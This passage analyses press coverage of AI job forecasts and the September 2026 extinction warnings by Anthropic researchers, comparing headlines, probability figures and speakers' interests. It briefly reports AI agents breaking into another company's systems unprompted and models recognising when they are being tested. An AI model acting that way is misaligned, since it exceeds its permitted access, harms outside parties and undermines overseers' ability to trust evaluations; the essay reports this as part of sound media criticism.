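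The journalist Derek Thompson was more open about the conflict between studies. He wrote in April 2025 that something alarming was happening to the job market, and later decided that AI was probably not to blame. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, he told readers that the Stanford paper was making him think about changing his mind again. His account accurately reflects how the evidence has shifted, which few news reports have room to describe.

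### What the public expects

Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent among adults under 30, but only from 69 to 72 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

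The question did not cover how many jobs would go, so someone who expects a loss of 1 percent gives the same answer as someone who expects Amodei's bloodbath. The 71 percent are therefore not all predicting mass unemployment. A Reuters and Ipsos poll measured that fear more directly. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* reports that more than 70 percent of Americans worried that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently".

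People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs without worrying about their own. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* tracks a question that the polling company YouGov has asked working Americans since January 2021 about how worried they are that automation could take over their own work within their lifetime. A plumber who thinks AI will eliminate most jobs in the offices where she works could tell Pew "fewer jobs" and tell YouGov she isn't worried, without contradicting herself. An accountant who retires next year could give the same two answers.

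The size of the gap is harder to establish than its existence, because Pew asks all adults what they expect and YouGov asks only workers what they fear. A better comparison would ask the same people both questions. The distinction still matters for judging coverage, because a story about national unemployment may change people's expectations without changing workers' fears for their own jobs. A headline that omits "entry-level", by contrast, gives a 50-year-old manager a new reason to worry about her own job.

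### Preparing people, or publicising a forecast?

Amodei defends his warning by saying that workers are "already a little bit better off" if somebody warns them. CFG's *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, from a Brussels think tank, makes a stronger version of the case without predicting mass job loss. Governments prepare for pandemics and energy shortages without knowing whether they will come. They could likewise test whether unemployment benefits, retraining and tax revenue would survive if AI became able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years. Better benefits would be useful even if the shock never came, and employment statistics may show the damage only when it is too late to prepare.

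This is a good argument for governments, which can insure against many futures at once, but it works less well for individuals. A student who gives up accounting because AI "will soon" take half of the junior jobs will have changed careers needlessly if the forecast is wrong. To decide, she needs to know which jobs are at risk, by when, and how likely the loss is. Headline writers dropped the types of job and the timeframe from Amodei's forecast, and he never gave a probability.

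The objection to the coverage is that it presented a businessman's forecast about his own product as a finding. Axios did point out the irony that Amodei had spent the day on stage promoting AI that could replace human workers. Even if executives gain from such warnings, their forecasts can still be right. The weakness is in the evidence, because readers of the interview could not tell whether "10–20 percent" came from an economic model or from intuition. A bank that published such a number would have to expect questions about its method.

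Editors had good reason to report the executive's fear because he runs one of the leading AI companies. They had much less reason to repeat his forecast for 18 months without saying whether it was coming true. By mid-2026, an editor could have given the forecast, its deadline, the 4.2 percent unemployment rate and the 19 percent gap for young workers in two sentences. A graduate would have learned more about her prospects from those sentences than from the word "bloodbath", and a government would have had as much reason to prepare.

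## How did the press report the extinction warnings of September 2026?

Most outlets quoted the extinction warnings of September 2026 correctly, but headlines and broadcasts often misstated who had given them, how soon the danger might come or how likely it was. Readers were unlikely to notice unless they looked up the original posts.

### From a resignation to the White House

People inside the AI companies had been asking for a slowdown since the summer. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems without being told to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus*, by the writer Robin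 Sloan (2026), quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

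*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) set out Coxon's argument more fully than most reports did. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers who see the danger keep working because they believe a rival would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

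Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to solve it. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", and that senior employees were generally the most concerned.

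Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) dated all three statements to Tuesday night, while Stanciuc dated Hubinger's reply to Wednesday. Time zones probably explain the difference, since Stanciuc's article went online at 7:33 on Wednesday morning Greenwich time, shortly after midnight in San Francisco.

Coxon's post had 86 million views by Wednesday morning, Harding reported in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* on the conservative site The Daily Wire. Huamani (2026) reported in an Associated Press story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that more than 100 million people had seen it overnight. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so the real audience was probably smaller.

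The first prominent dissent came on Thursday 10 September, when President Donald Trump dismissed fears of extinction as he left Dallas. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke at an investment conference the same day, and Axios summarized his view in the headline of *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) as "AI fears designed to generate cybersecurity business".

On Friday, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access inside the company, and asked the government for a competition-law waiver so that rival companies could work together on safety. Sam Altman endorsed the idea the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, noted that their three companies build most of the advanced models that the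 United States is using in its race with China.

Trump responded on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland, saying that "we can put guardrails" on AI but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quoted a post from Monday 14 September in which he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*, that Trump repeated the word "hoax" in a surprise phone call to Huang.

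### What readers and viewers met first

The table compares the headlines and opening words of four written reports and two television programmes. The CBS News report is *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The television openings come from *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a Fox News column that criticised them.

| Outlet and date | Headline or opening words | Who gives the warning | Probability and time span | Dissent |
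|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 9 September | "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" | Three Anthropic researchers | "This decade", no probability | None |
| Associated Press (Huamani), 9 September | "Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development" | Coxon | Neither | None |
| CBS News, 9 September | "Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" | Hubinger, unnamed | More than 10%, no time span | None |
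| The Daily Wire (Harding), 9 September | "Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits" | Coxon | "By the end of the decade", no probability | None |
| NBC's *Today*, 14 September | "Doomsday warning!" | "The country's leading developers of AI" | Neither | None |
| ABC's *World News Tonight*, 15 September | "President Trump rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI" | Three rival companies and "a former AI researcher" | Greater than 10% "in a decade" | Trump |

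None of the six gave any evidence in these first words. The evidence that came later was mostly about the summer's security incidents. On NBC, Savannah Guthrie asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried people should be. He answered "Extremely worried" and described the July incident. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced such incidents, about a week apart, and had paused some tests while adding safeguards.

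The Associated Press story was the calmest of the six, but its framing was not measured. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all". Huamani wrote that "some working on AI development" believe it could "threaten human life", which describes a smaller group and a milder fear. The story left out Hubinger, his estimate and any expert who disagreed. Its readers would have been less frightened than readers of CBS's headline, but would have learned less about what people at Anthropic think.

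Axios ran a far more frightening headline above a more careful article. The article called the situation "self-evidently scary" but described the warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". It reported the accusation that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. It also said that "nobody is warning AI is an imminent high-level threat", which is hard to reconcile with Marks's "next few years" a few paragraphs earlier.

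The BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Nobody could dismiss him as an unknown, which removed one weakness of the Coxon story. But in an interview with a single guest, any dissent has to come from the interviewer.

Headlines also differed over who was to blame. Business and technology publications often led with the companies' behaviour, as in *Fortune*'s *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) and Stanciuc. Axios, CBS and City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* led with AI itself. In Entman's terms, the first group presented reckless companies as the cause of the problem, while the second presented AI as the cause. Coxon's posts support both readings, but his main complaint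 was about the companies, and readers can do more about a company than about a technology.

### How Trump's reply changed the story

By 14 September most new headlines were about the president. Reporters agreed on what he had said, so the differences lay mainly in the verb:

- Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, a report for the public broadcaster NPR, used the mildest one, a day before the "hoax" post.
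- CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) set the president against people who might be expected to know more.
- CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), from Singapore, kept his phrase in quotation marks and mentioned the warnings without judging them.
- The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax': Donald Trump dismisses fears over AI* led with whom he blamed.
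- Kovacs (2026), in *‘Deviants’ foul play’: Trump shatters apocalyptic A.I. fears as a scam*, wrote for WorldNetDaily, a right-wing site. "Shatters" implies that Trump had refuted the fears, although he had only denied them.

The reply gave broadcasters the dissent that their coverage had lacked, but the dissent was political. ABC's viewers learned from the exchange that Trump disagreed with three company heads, but not whether AI researchers disagree with one another, which would have told them more about the danger. Bengio and his co-authors had acknowledged in 2024 that experts lack a consensus on how such risks arise.

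### How the 10 percent travelled

In one sentence, Hubinger indicated that the figure was his own judgement, that it was a minimum, that it covered the next ten years, and that he worked at Anthropic. Each of these details was missing from at least one report.

The technology site Tom's Hardware ran one of the two headlines closest to the original, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, which continued "in the next 10 years". The Chinese business site TMTPost ran the other, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* ("Anthropic researcher says probability of AI 'exterminating humanity' in the next decade exceeds 10%"). The San Francisco site SFist rounded the figure down in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). The least accurate headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), appeared on Auton AI News, a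 small website, and attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's deadline.

| Version | Size | Time span | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | More than 10% | Next decade | Hubinger, "personally" |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | More than 10% | Next 10 years | Anthropic safety researcher |
| TMTPost, headline | More than 10% | Next decade | Anthropic researcher |
| CBS News, headline | More than 10% | None | Anthropic researcher |
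| Maxwell, headline | 10% | Within 10 years | Anthropic researcher |
| Chen, headline | 10% | By 2030 | Coxon |
| ABC, 15 September | Greater than 10% | In a decade | "A former AI researcher" |

The disagreement over "this decade" and "within ten years" comes from merging two people's statements. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability for "the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Axios opened by reporting that all three researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which matches what Coxon said and perhaps what Marks said. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* reported that Hubinger had "reaffirmed" Coxon's point about the end of the decade. This is understandable because Hubinger had called Coxon correct, but his own probability was for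 a longer period.

The six-year difference matters. Suppose that Hubinger's figure were exactly 10 percent and that the danger were the same every year. The chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years after his post, would then be

$$1 - 0.9^{4.3/10} \approx 0.044$$

or a little over 4 percent. Chen's headline more than doubles that. Hubinger may well expect the danger to vary from year to year, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from his figure for 2036.

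Maxwell's headline dropped "more than", which made Hubinger look less worried than he may be. Somebody who thinks extinction has a 60 percent chance could truthfully write ">10%", whereas "10%" sounds like a best guess. The summary under the headline added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in the sentence where Hubinger gave his estimate. If 10 percent is the chance when safeguards fail, the overall chance must be lower.

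CBS's headline has a different problem, because it combined "chance" with "could". Read literally, a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is the chance that AI becomes able to, whether or not it ever does. Hubinger's own wording allows that reading, since his "it" refers back to a sentence containing "could". Stanciuc and Maxwell both took him to mean the chance of extinction itself, which is the more natural reading.

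ABC reported the number and the time span correctly but wrongly described Hubinger as a former researcher. He was running the relevant research at Anthropic when he gave the estimate, so ABC made him sound less authoritative than he was. The most likely explanation is that somebody confused him with Coxon.

Several reports made clear that the 10 percent figure was a personal judgement. Axios and Stanciuc printed Hubinger's sentence in full, and Stanciuc also explained that it was a personal estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) kept his "I personally", and TMTPost's text had an equivalent. The headlines by CBS, Tom's Hardware and Maxwell attributed the number to a "researcher", which is accurate but may lead readers to assume that research produced it. Hubinger's reply did not cite a calculation.

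TMTPost and Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considers today's models low-risk. According to TMTPost, he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. A reader who sees only the figure ">10%" might think that current chatbots are the danger.

Hubinger's remark about Anthropic's plans also lost its qualifiers in the press. He had written that the company did "not yet" have a plan and was not "clearly" on track. Stanciuc quoted this correctly, then told readers that Anthropic had no plan "and is not on a path to finding one". Chen put the words "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, though Hubinger had not used that phrase.

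### Objections to the coverage

The technology writer Karl Bode objected that Coxon had offered no evidence and that reporters treated a recent hire as an authority. The second objection seems partly fair, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Its headline called him a "whistleblower", but he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to do so later.

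After three years inside two AI companies, he was a good witness to what their researchers believe, and Hubinger and Marks quickly confirmed his account of Anthropic. He had less authority on whether those beliefs are right, since he was one researcher with an opinion, but headlines such as "AI Could 'Kill Us All'" drew attention to that question.

Bode's complaint about evidence fits Coxon's posts better than his interview with Axios the next day. In the posts, Coxon mainly appealed to the speed of recent progress. In the interview, he said that models now know when people are testing them and "will think about the fact", and that the summer's incidents had made the danger evident. If models can recognise a test, their good behaviour in it is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. That supports his claim that oversight is getting harder, but it is not nearly enough to show that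 everyone will die.

The Irish journalist Hugh Linehan complained that the coverage gave readers too few answers. A reporter who covers AI felt the same, writing in Fortune (2026) that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". In Entman's terms, much of the coverage on 9 September lacked a remedy, though Coxon had proposed that AI companies and governments coordinate and slow down. BetaKit gave readers more to act on than CBS's headline did. It included Coxon's hope that the July incident would make companies more willing to do so, along with a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI and an article by Yoshua Bengio arguing that it was "not too late".

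Hubinger's reply did not explain how AI would kill everyone or why the estimate was 10 percent instead of 1 or 50, so reporters would have had to ask him or find another expert. By 14 September, six days after the posts, the speed of the story was a poor excuse for leaving these questions out.

Fox News complained in a column that the networks broadcast "forecasts, not facts". It was right that "Doomsday warning!" is a frightening way to open a morning programme, and the phrase didn't indicate how likely extinction was or when it might happen. But the same objection would apply to weather reports and election coverage, which are full of forecasts. A good weather forecast is backed by a long record of past forecasts that people can compare with the weather. Nobody has such a record for human extinction, which is a reason to explain where the estimate came from, not to ignore it. Trump's assurance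 that these things "won't happen" was also a forecast, and he gave no more support for it.

On 9 September Bret Baier interviewed Coxon about the warning on Fox News's *Special Report*, which promoted the interview online with the words "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". The Daily Wire, which had itself run Harding's report, cited the interview in an article against "AI hysteria", alongside similar stories by *Variety*, *TIME* and NBC News. Right-leaning outlets therefore covered the warning much as other outlets did for the first day or two, and several turned against it as Trump did. The timing is consistent with political loyalty, but also with ordinary second thoughts about a viral story.

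Some of the sharpest scepticism appeared in news reports rather than columns. Coxon had written that "no other human activity" poses this level of danger. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* replied that "other human activity" would have to include greenhouse gas emissions and a current war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. The reply took two sentences and needed no outside expert, and readers could judge the comparison for themselves.

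Critics could exaggerate too. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted Hubinger accurately in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but the headline turned a prediction into a threat and was more alarming than anything on NBC. Hubinger had said what he feared might happen, not that anyone intended it. The headline does contain a serious moral point, since people who believe their work may kill everyone owe the public an explanation for continuing.

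### Why the warnings were news anyway

The first argument for the coverage is that Coxon's claim about his colleagues' beliefs was true of at least some senior ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observed that people had said the same thing before in one form or another. Hubinger's reply was less familiar because he was in charge of alignment research at a leading AI company, and he had publicly given a figure above 10 percent and admitted that his employer had no plan yet. If the head of safety research at an aircraft manufacturer wrote something comparable about its planes, editors would report it without waiting for proof of a crash.

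Axios added that these researchers see models the public does not, so it would be "reckless not to take them seriously". Early access gives them knowledge of what AI can do, but it may not help them estimate the chance of extinction, which also depends on how governments, companies and ordinary people respond. Critics also disagree about whether the researchers' commercial interests lead them to overstate or understate the risk.

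The July incident is a partial answer to the complaint about forecasts, because it had already happened. It was good evidence that AI agents can cause harm nobody ordered, which is a reason to take warnings about control more seriously. NBC was justified in discussing it on 14 September, but Guthrie then moved to "apocalyptic outcomes" and needed to explain how one might lead to the other.

The company heads' agreement supports some of the coverage but not all of it. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown on 11 September, so editors could not have relied on that when they reported the resignation two days earlier, though they could have cited Pachocki's statement and the staff petition. By the time NBC and ABC led their programmes with the story, the three rivals had publicly asked for restraint on their own industry, which would have been major news even without the word "extinction".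 But as with the 2023 statement, people with very different estimates of the risk could support the executives' call, so it did not corroborate Hubinger's 10 percent.

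## Who supplies the warnings, and do their interests matter?

Many of the people who warned of extinction in September 2026 worked for AI companies, and a few of them had fortunes at stake. Anthropic's seven founders, including Dario Amodei, hold about $200 billion in almost equal shares, or nearly $29 billion each (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). Critics suspected that the warnings were a kind of advertising that reporters had printed for free.

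### Who gets to speak in AI news

Before ChatGPT, companies were prominent voices in AI news but supplied very few of its predictions of catastrophe. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, collected 2,594 articles printed between November 2020 and November 2022. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven coders found 6,841 interpretations of AI in 1,588 of the articles and noted who offered each one.

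The researchers also tried to measure the same thing with software. A program picked out the named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, and two of the researchers sorted the names by type.

| Who speaks | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, in their own words | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Companies and other economic actors | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
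| Experts who are not scientists | 6.3% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Citizens and interest groups | About 2% | About 6% |
| Military and judiciary | 0.7% | 6.2% |

The software found ten times the share of politicians that human coders did because it did not distinguish speaking from being mentioned. It would count "The chancellor visited a robotics laboratory", although she expresses no view of AI. It also missed most journalists, because they rarely name themselves when they interpret AI. The human coding is therefore the better guide to who spoke. The paper reports that the two sets of shares did not differ significantly, but the printed test value (56.2, with 7 degrees of freedom) would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

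The two methods also gave different results for tone. In articles about AI's practical uses and misuses, the human coders found mostly favourable views, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software rated the emotional tone of words without their context, so it could misclassify a sentence like "AI spots deadly tumours early" as negative.

Of the interpretations that did not come from journalists, economic actors supplied 36 percent, scientists 31 percent and politicians 9 percent. The human coders found 277 interpretations in which AI escapes control, takes over or destroys humanity, about 4 percent of all interpretations. Journalists supplied 175 of these, while citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts supplied 51. Economic actors supplied 21, compared with 144 in which they described AI as a breakthrough that would lead to a bright future.

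The sample ends two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Six months later, the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, so the balance has probably changed. But the older figures show that businesses could promote AI for years without frightening people.

Rasmus Nielsen's article for the Reuters Institute describes how reporters help AI companies by often taking their claims at face value. In 2018, nearly 60 percent of British news articles about AI dealt with an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, so the company that prompts a story can also supply the person who explains it. The British coverage encouraged readers to expect technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem". Canadian researchers similarly found that journalists treated AI mainly as business news and quoted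 few critics.

A claim that AI will kill everyone can reach readers the same way as a claim that it will cure every disease. In both cases, a reporter on deadline quotes someone important and has no quick way to check what they say.

### The warning as a sales pitch

The accusation that extinction warnings help to sell AI has four steps:

1. A company's chief executive or researcher warns that AI could kill everyone.
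2. Anything able to do that must be extraordinarily powerful.
3. Investors want to own such a technology, and employers want to use it.
4. Frightened governments write rules that established companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings serve as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to. He points out that AI is enormously expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for trillion-dollar stock-market listings. Their investors need a reason to believe that the technology will be worth the money. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he accepts that the risks can be real.

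The fourth step is a prediction in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) that talk of doomsday will prepare the way for protectionist AI laws. Bode adds that this talk distances executives from their bad decisions, since a machine that escapes control seems to be nobody's fault.

The step from danger to usefulness is weak, because something can be dangerous and still be useless to ordinary customers, as a nerve agent is. The danger Evan Hubinger described is an AI system that does not pursue the goals its makers intended, which most customers would regard as a defect. Serazio's own research also fits this part of the argument badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. In paid advertising, companies apparently prefer to offer help with things like book clubs and fan letters.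 Investors may respond differently, because they are buying a share in what the technology becomes.

Whether regulation favours the leading AI companies depends on the rule. An expensive licence protects companies that can pay for it. The kind of slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk requested would hold back the leaders, though it might also stop others from catching up. Amodei's request for a waiver from competition law gives stronger grounds for suspicion, since it would let the largest companies coordinate. But they might need to coordinate even if their only motive were safety.

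### How the news makes an expert

Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is concerned more with authority than with money. He complains that reporters assumed the people who make the technology know best, and hardly examined why anyone should trust Coxon and Hubinger on the fate of humanity. In his view, the industry has encouraged this assumption for years by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and the image of the brilliant male inventor whose work ordinary people can't understand. He suspects that the inventors now believe it themselves.

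Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her point is that journalists help create experts by deciding whom to consult and about what. Once an engineer has been presented on one programme as an authority on human extinction, producers elsewhere have a reason to book the same guest.

The *Newsnight* interview with Geoffrey Hinton shows what can go wrong. Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". By Ball's account, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply "Wow. Oh my god."

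In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the problem to the field's name and argues that the term was already marketing when John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal. It put unrelated research under one attractive label. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess or match faces, and Bender thinks this encourages people to imagine a single technology that can do everything. A headline such as "AI could kill all humans" may benefit from that impression. But the objection was stronger a few years ago, before one language model could translate, write software and do advanced mathematics.

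Bender's point about expertise also applies to people who dismiss the danger. A linguist, a science writer and the president of the United States have no special training in estimating the chance of extinction either. Editors could limit each guest to questions within their expertise. An engineer can explain what a model did in a test, and a specialist in biological weapons can say whether an AI system's instructions would work.

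### Do the warners have anything to gain?

Some prominent warnings come from outside the companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio works at a university. AI companies may have adopted the idea and gained from it, but they did not invent it, since it is older than they are. Ball's subtitle calls it "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", but his article mentions Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded.

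People who deny the danger can have interests too. Jensen Huang's company sells chips that AI developers would need fewer of if they slowed down. Bode opens his articles by asking for paid subscriptions, though his interest is trivial next to Huang's or Amodei's. Anyone who dismisses a warning because its author earns money from AI has to treat reassurance the same way, but a claim can be true even if the person making it profits when others believe it.

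Critics and defenders of Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the September coverage, disagreed about whether he had made a sacrifice. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Bode wrote that Coxon had spoken up only after making "a small fortune". Ten days earlier, in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode had complained that such researchers spoke up after "years of making a ton of money".

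These accounts are compatible. Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and Axios reported that he still held OpenAI equity, which could be worth a lot of money. So he may well be rich even if he left Anthropic with no shares, and he probably did give up a substantial sum. But Bode gave neither a figure nor a source, and Axios relied on Coxon's word and did not estimate the value of what he gave up.

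The length of his employment matters less than it seems to. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) repeated a report that he had spent about six weeks at Anthropic, or at most a few months. Either way, he would have left without shares under the six-month rule he described to Axios.

Retelling confused the story further. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, changed "equity" to "stock options", which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Kanchwala also wrote that Coxon had "no financial incentive left in staying", which is backwards, since staying two more months would have earned him shares. Leaving before then removed a reason for him to talk up the company.

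Coxon's remark covered only Anthropic's valuation. If extinction warnings make all AI companies look more valuable, he could still gain through his OpenAI equity. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and wanted governments to intervene, which would be an odd way to raise its value. Someone who believes the warnings are a sales pitch might answer that the accusation is good publicity, but if praise and condemnation both count as advertising, nothing Coxon could have said would count against that theory. A fairer test would be whether investment and sales rise more after prominent warnings than in similar periods without them.

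KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that all seven Anthropic founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. At the valuation Gerut used, each would keep almost $6 billion. The promise reduces their personal interest in the share price but doesn't remove it, and people who hope to fund good causes also have a reason to want the shares to do well.

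### The movements behind the warnings

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies media coverage of technology, thinks reporters have been looking for the wrong interest behind the warnings. She argues in Freethink that fear of AI catastrophe spread through two overlapping movements that news reports seldom mention. Rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, try to improve how people reason, and many of their leading figures regard advanced AI as an existential risk. Effective altruists look for the ways of giving that do the most good, and many have concluded that even a small chance of extinction justifies heavy spending.

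Weiss-Blatt names three donors who financed much of this work: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She holds them responsible for the spread of "hundreds of organizations" concerned with existential risk from AI. She also notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Readers would not learn this from a description of the institute as simply a nonprofit.

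This account conflicts with the sales-pitch argument, because Weiss-Blatt describes people who want to stop AI companies, while Serazio describes warnings that help the companies sell. One of the movements' main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000, long before the present companies existed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. He has a reason to exaggerate his forum's importance, but if he is even roughly right, the companies' leaders got their fear from the movements. They could then believe it sincerely and also profit from it, which would reconcile the two accounts. Weiss-Blatt's contrast between optimists who build AI and "doomsayers" who try to stop them does not describe Hubinger or Amodei, who do both.

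The shared history also weakens an earlier reply to the critics. Agreement among Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei would be considerable evidence if they had reached their conclusions separately, but it is weaker evidence if they partly absorbed those conclusions from the same books and circle of people.

Journalists whom Weiss-Blatt interviewed explained the frightening coverage without mentioning donors. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that congratulating a company holds nobody accountable, and that he wasn't surprised that negative scenarios get more clicks. Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, said that AI's implications are more extreme than those of social media and so produce more extreme feelings. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of science fiction. The little evidence on readership supports them. A *Guardian* journalist reported in 2023 that an article on AI's worst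 cases had attracted five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases, a difference that would give editors a reason to run frightening stories without any influence from donors.

Some of the movements' money has gone to journalism, although Weiss-Blatt's article gives no example of a donor influencing a news story. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz backs. The center says its donors have no influence over the reporting. Bankman-Fried's family foundation gave a grant in 2022 to Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. That November, Vox disclosed the grant in an article that published his embarrassing private messages. The case is reassuring about that newsroom, but it cannot rule out subtler effects elsewhere, such as on which subjects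 get a full-time reporter.

Funders of safety research can say that people who believe in a danger will naturally pay to reduce it, but their position is less simple when the money comes from AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Much of the next wave of funding depends on AI companies going public. An organisation like Redwood might be tempted to find danger because its donors expect it, or to go easy on the companies whose share prices will pay for its future grants. These temptations do not exactly offset each other, and neither shows that Redwood's investigation was wrong.

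As a remedy, Weiss-Blatt asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She says she does not expect them to denounce every claim. Reporters could usually give this background in a clause, and it would be just as useful when they quote Nvidia.

### How far to discount an interested source

A source's interest affects how much a warning should change a reader's mind. The relevant comparison is between how likely the person would be to give the warning if the danger were serious and how likely if it were not:

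$$\text{odds after the warning} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{serious danger})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{no serious danger})}$$

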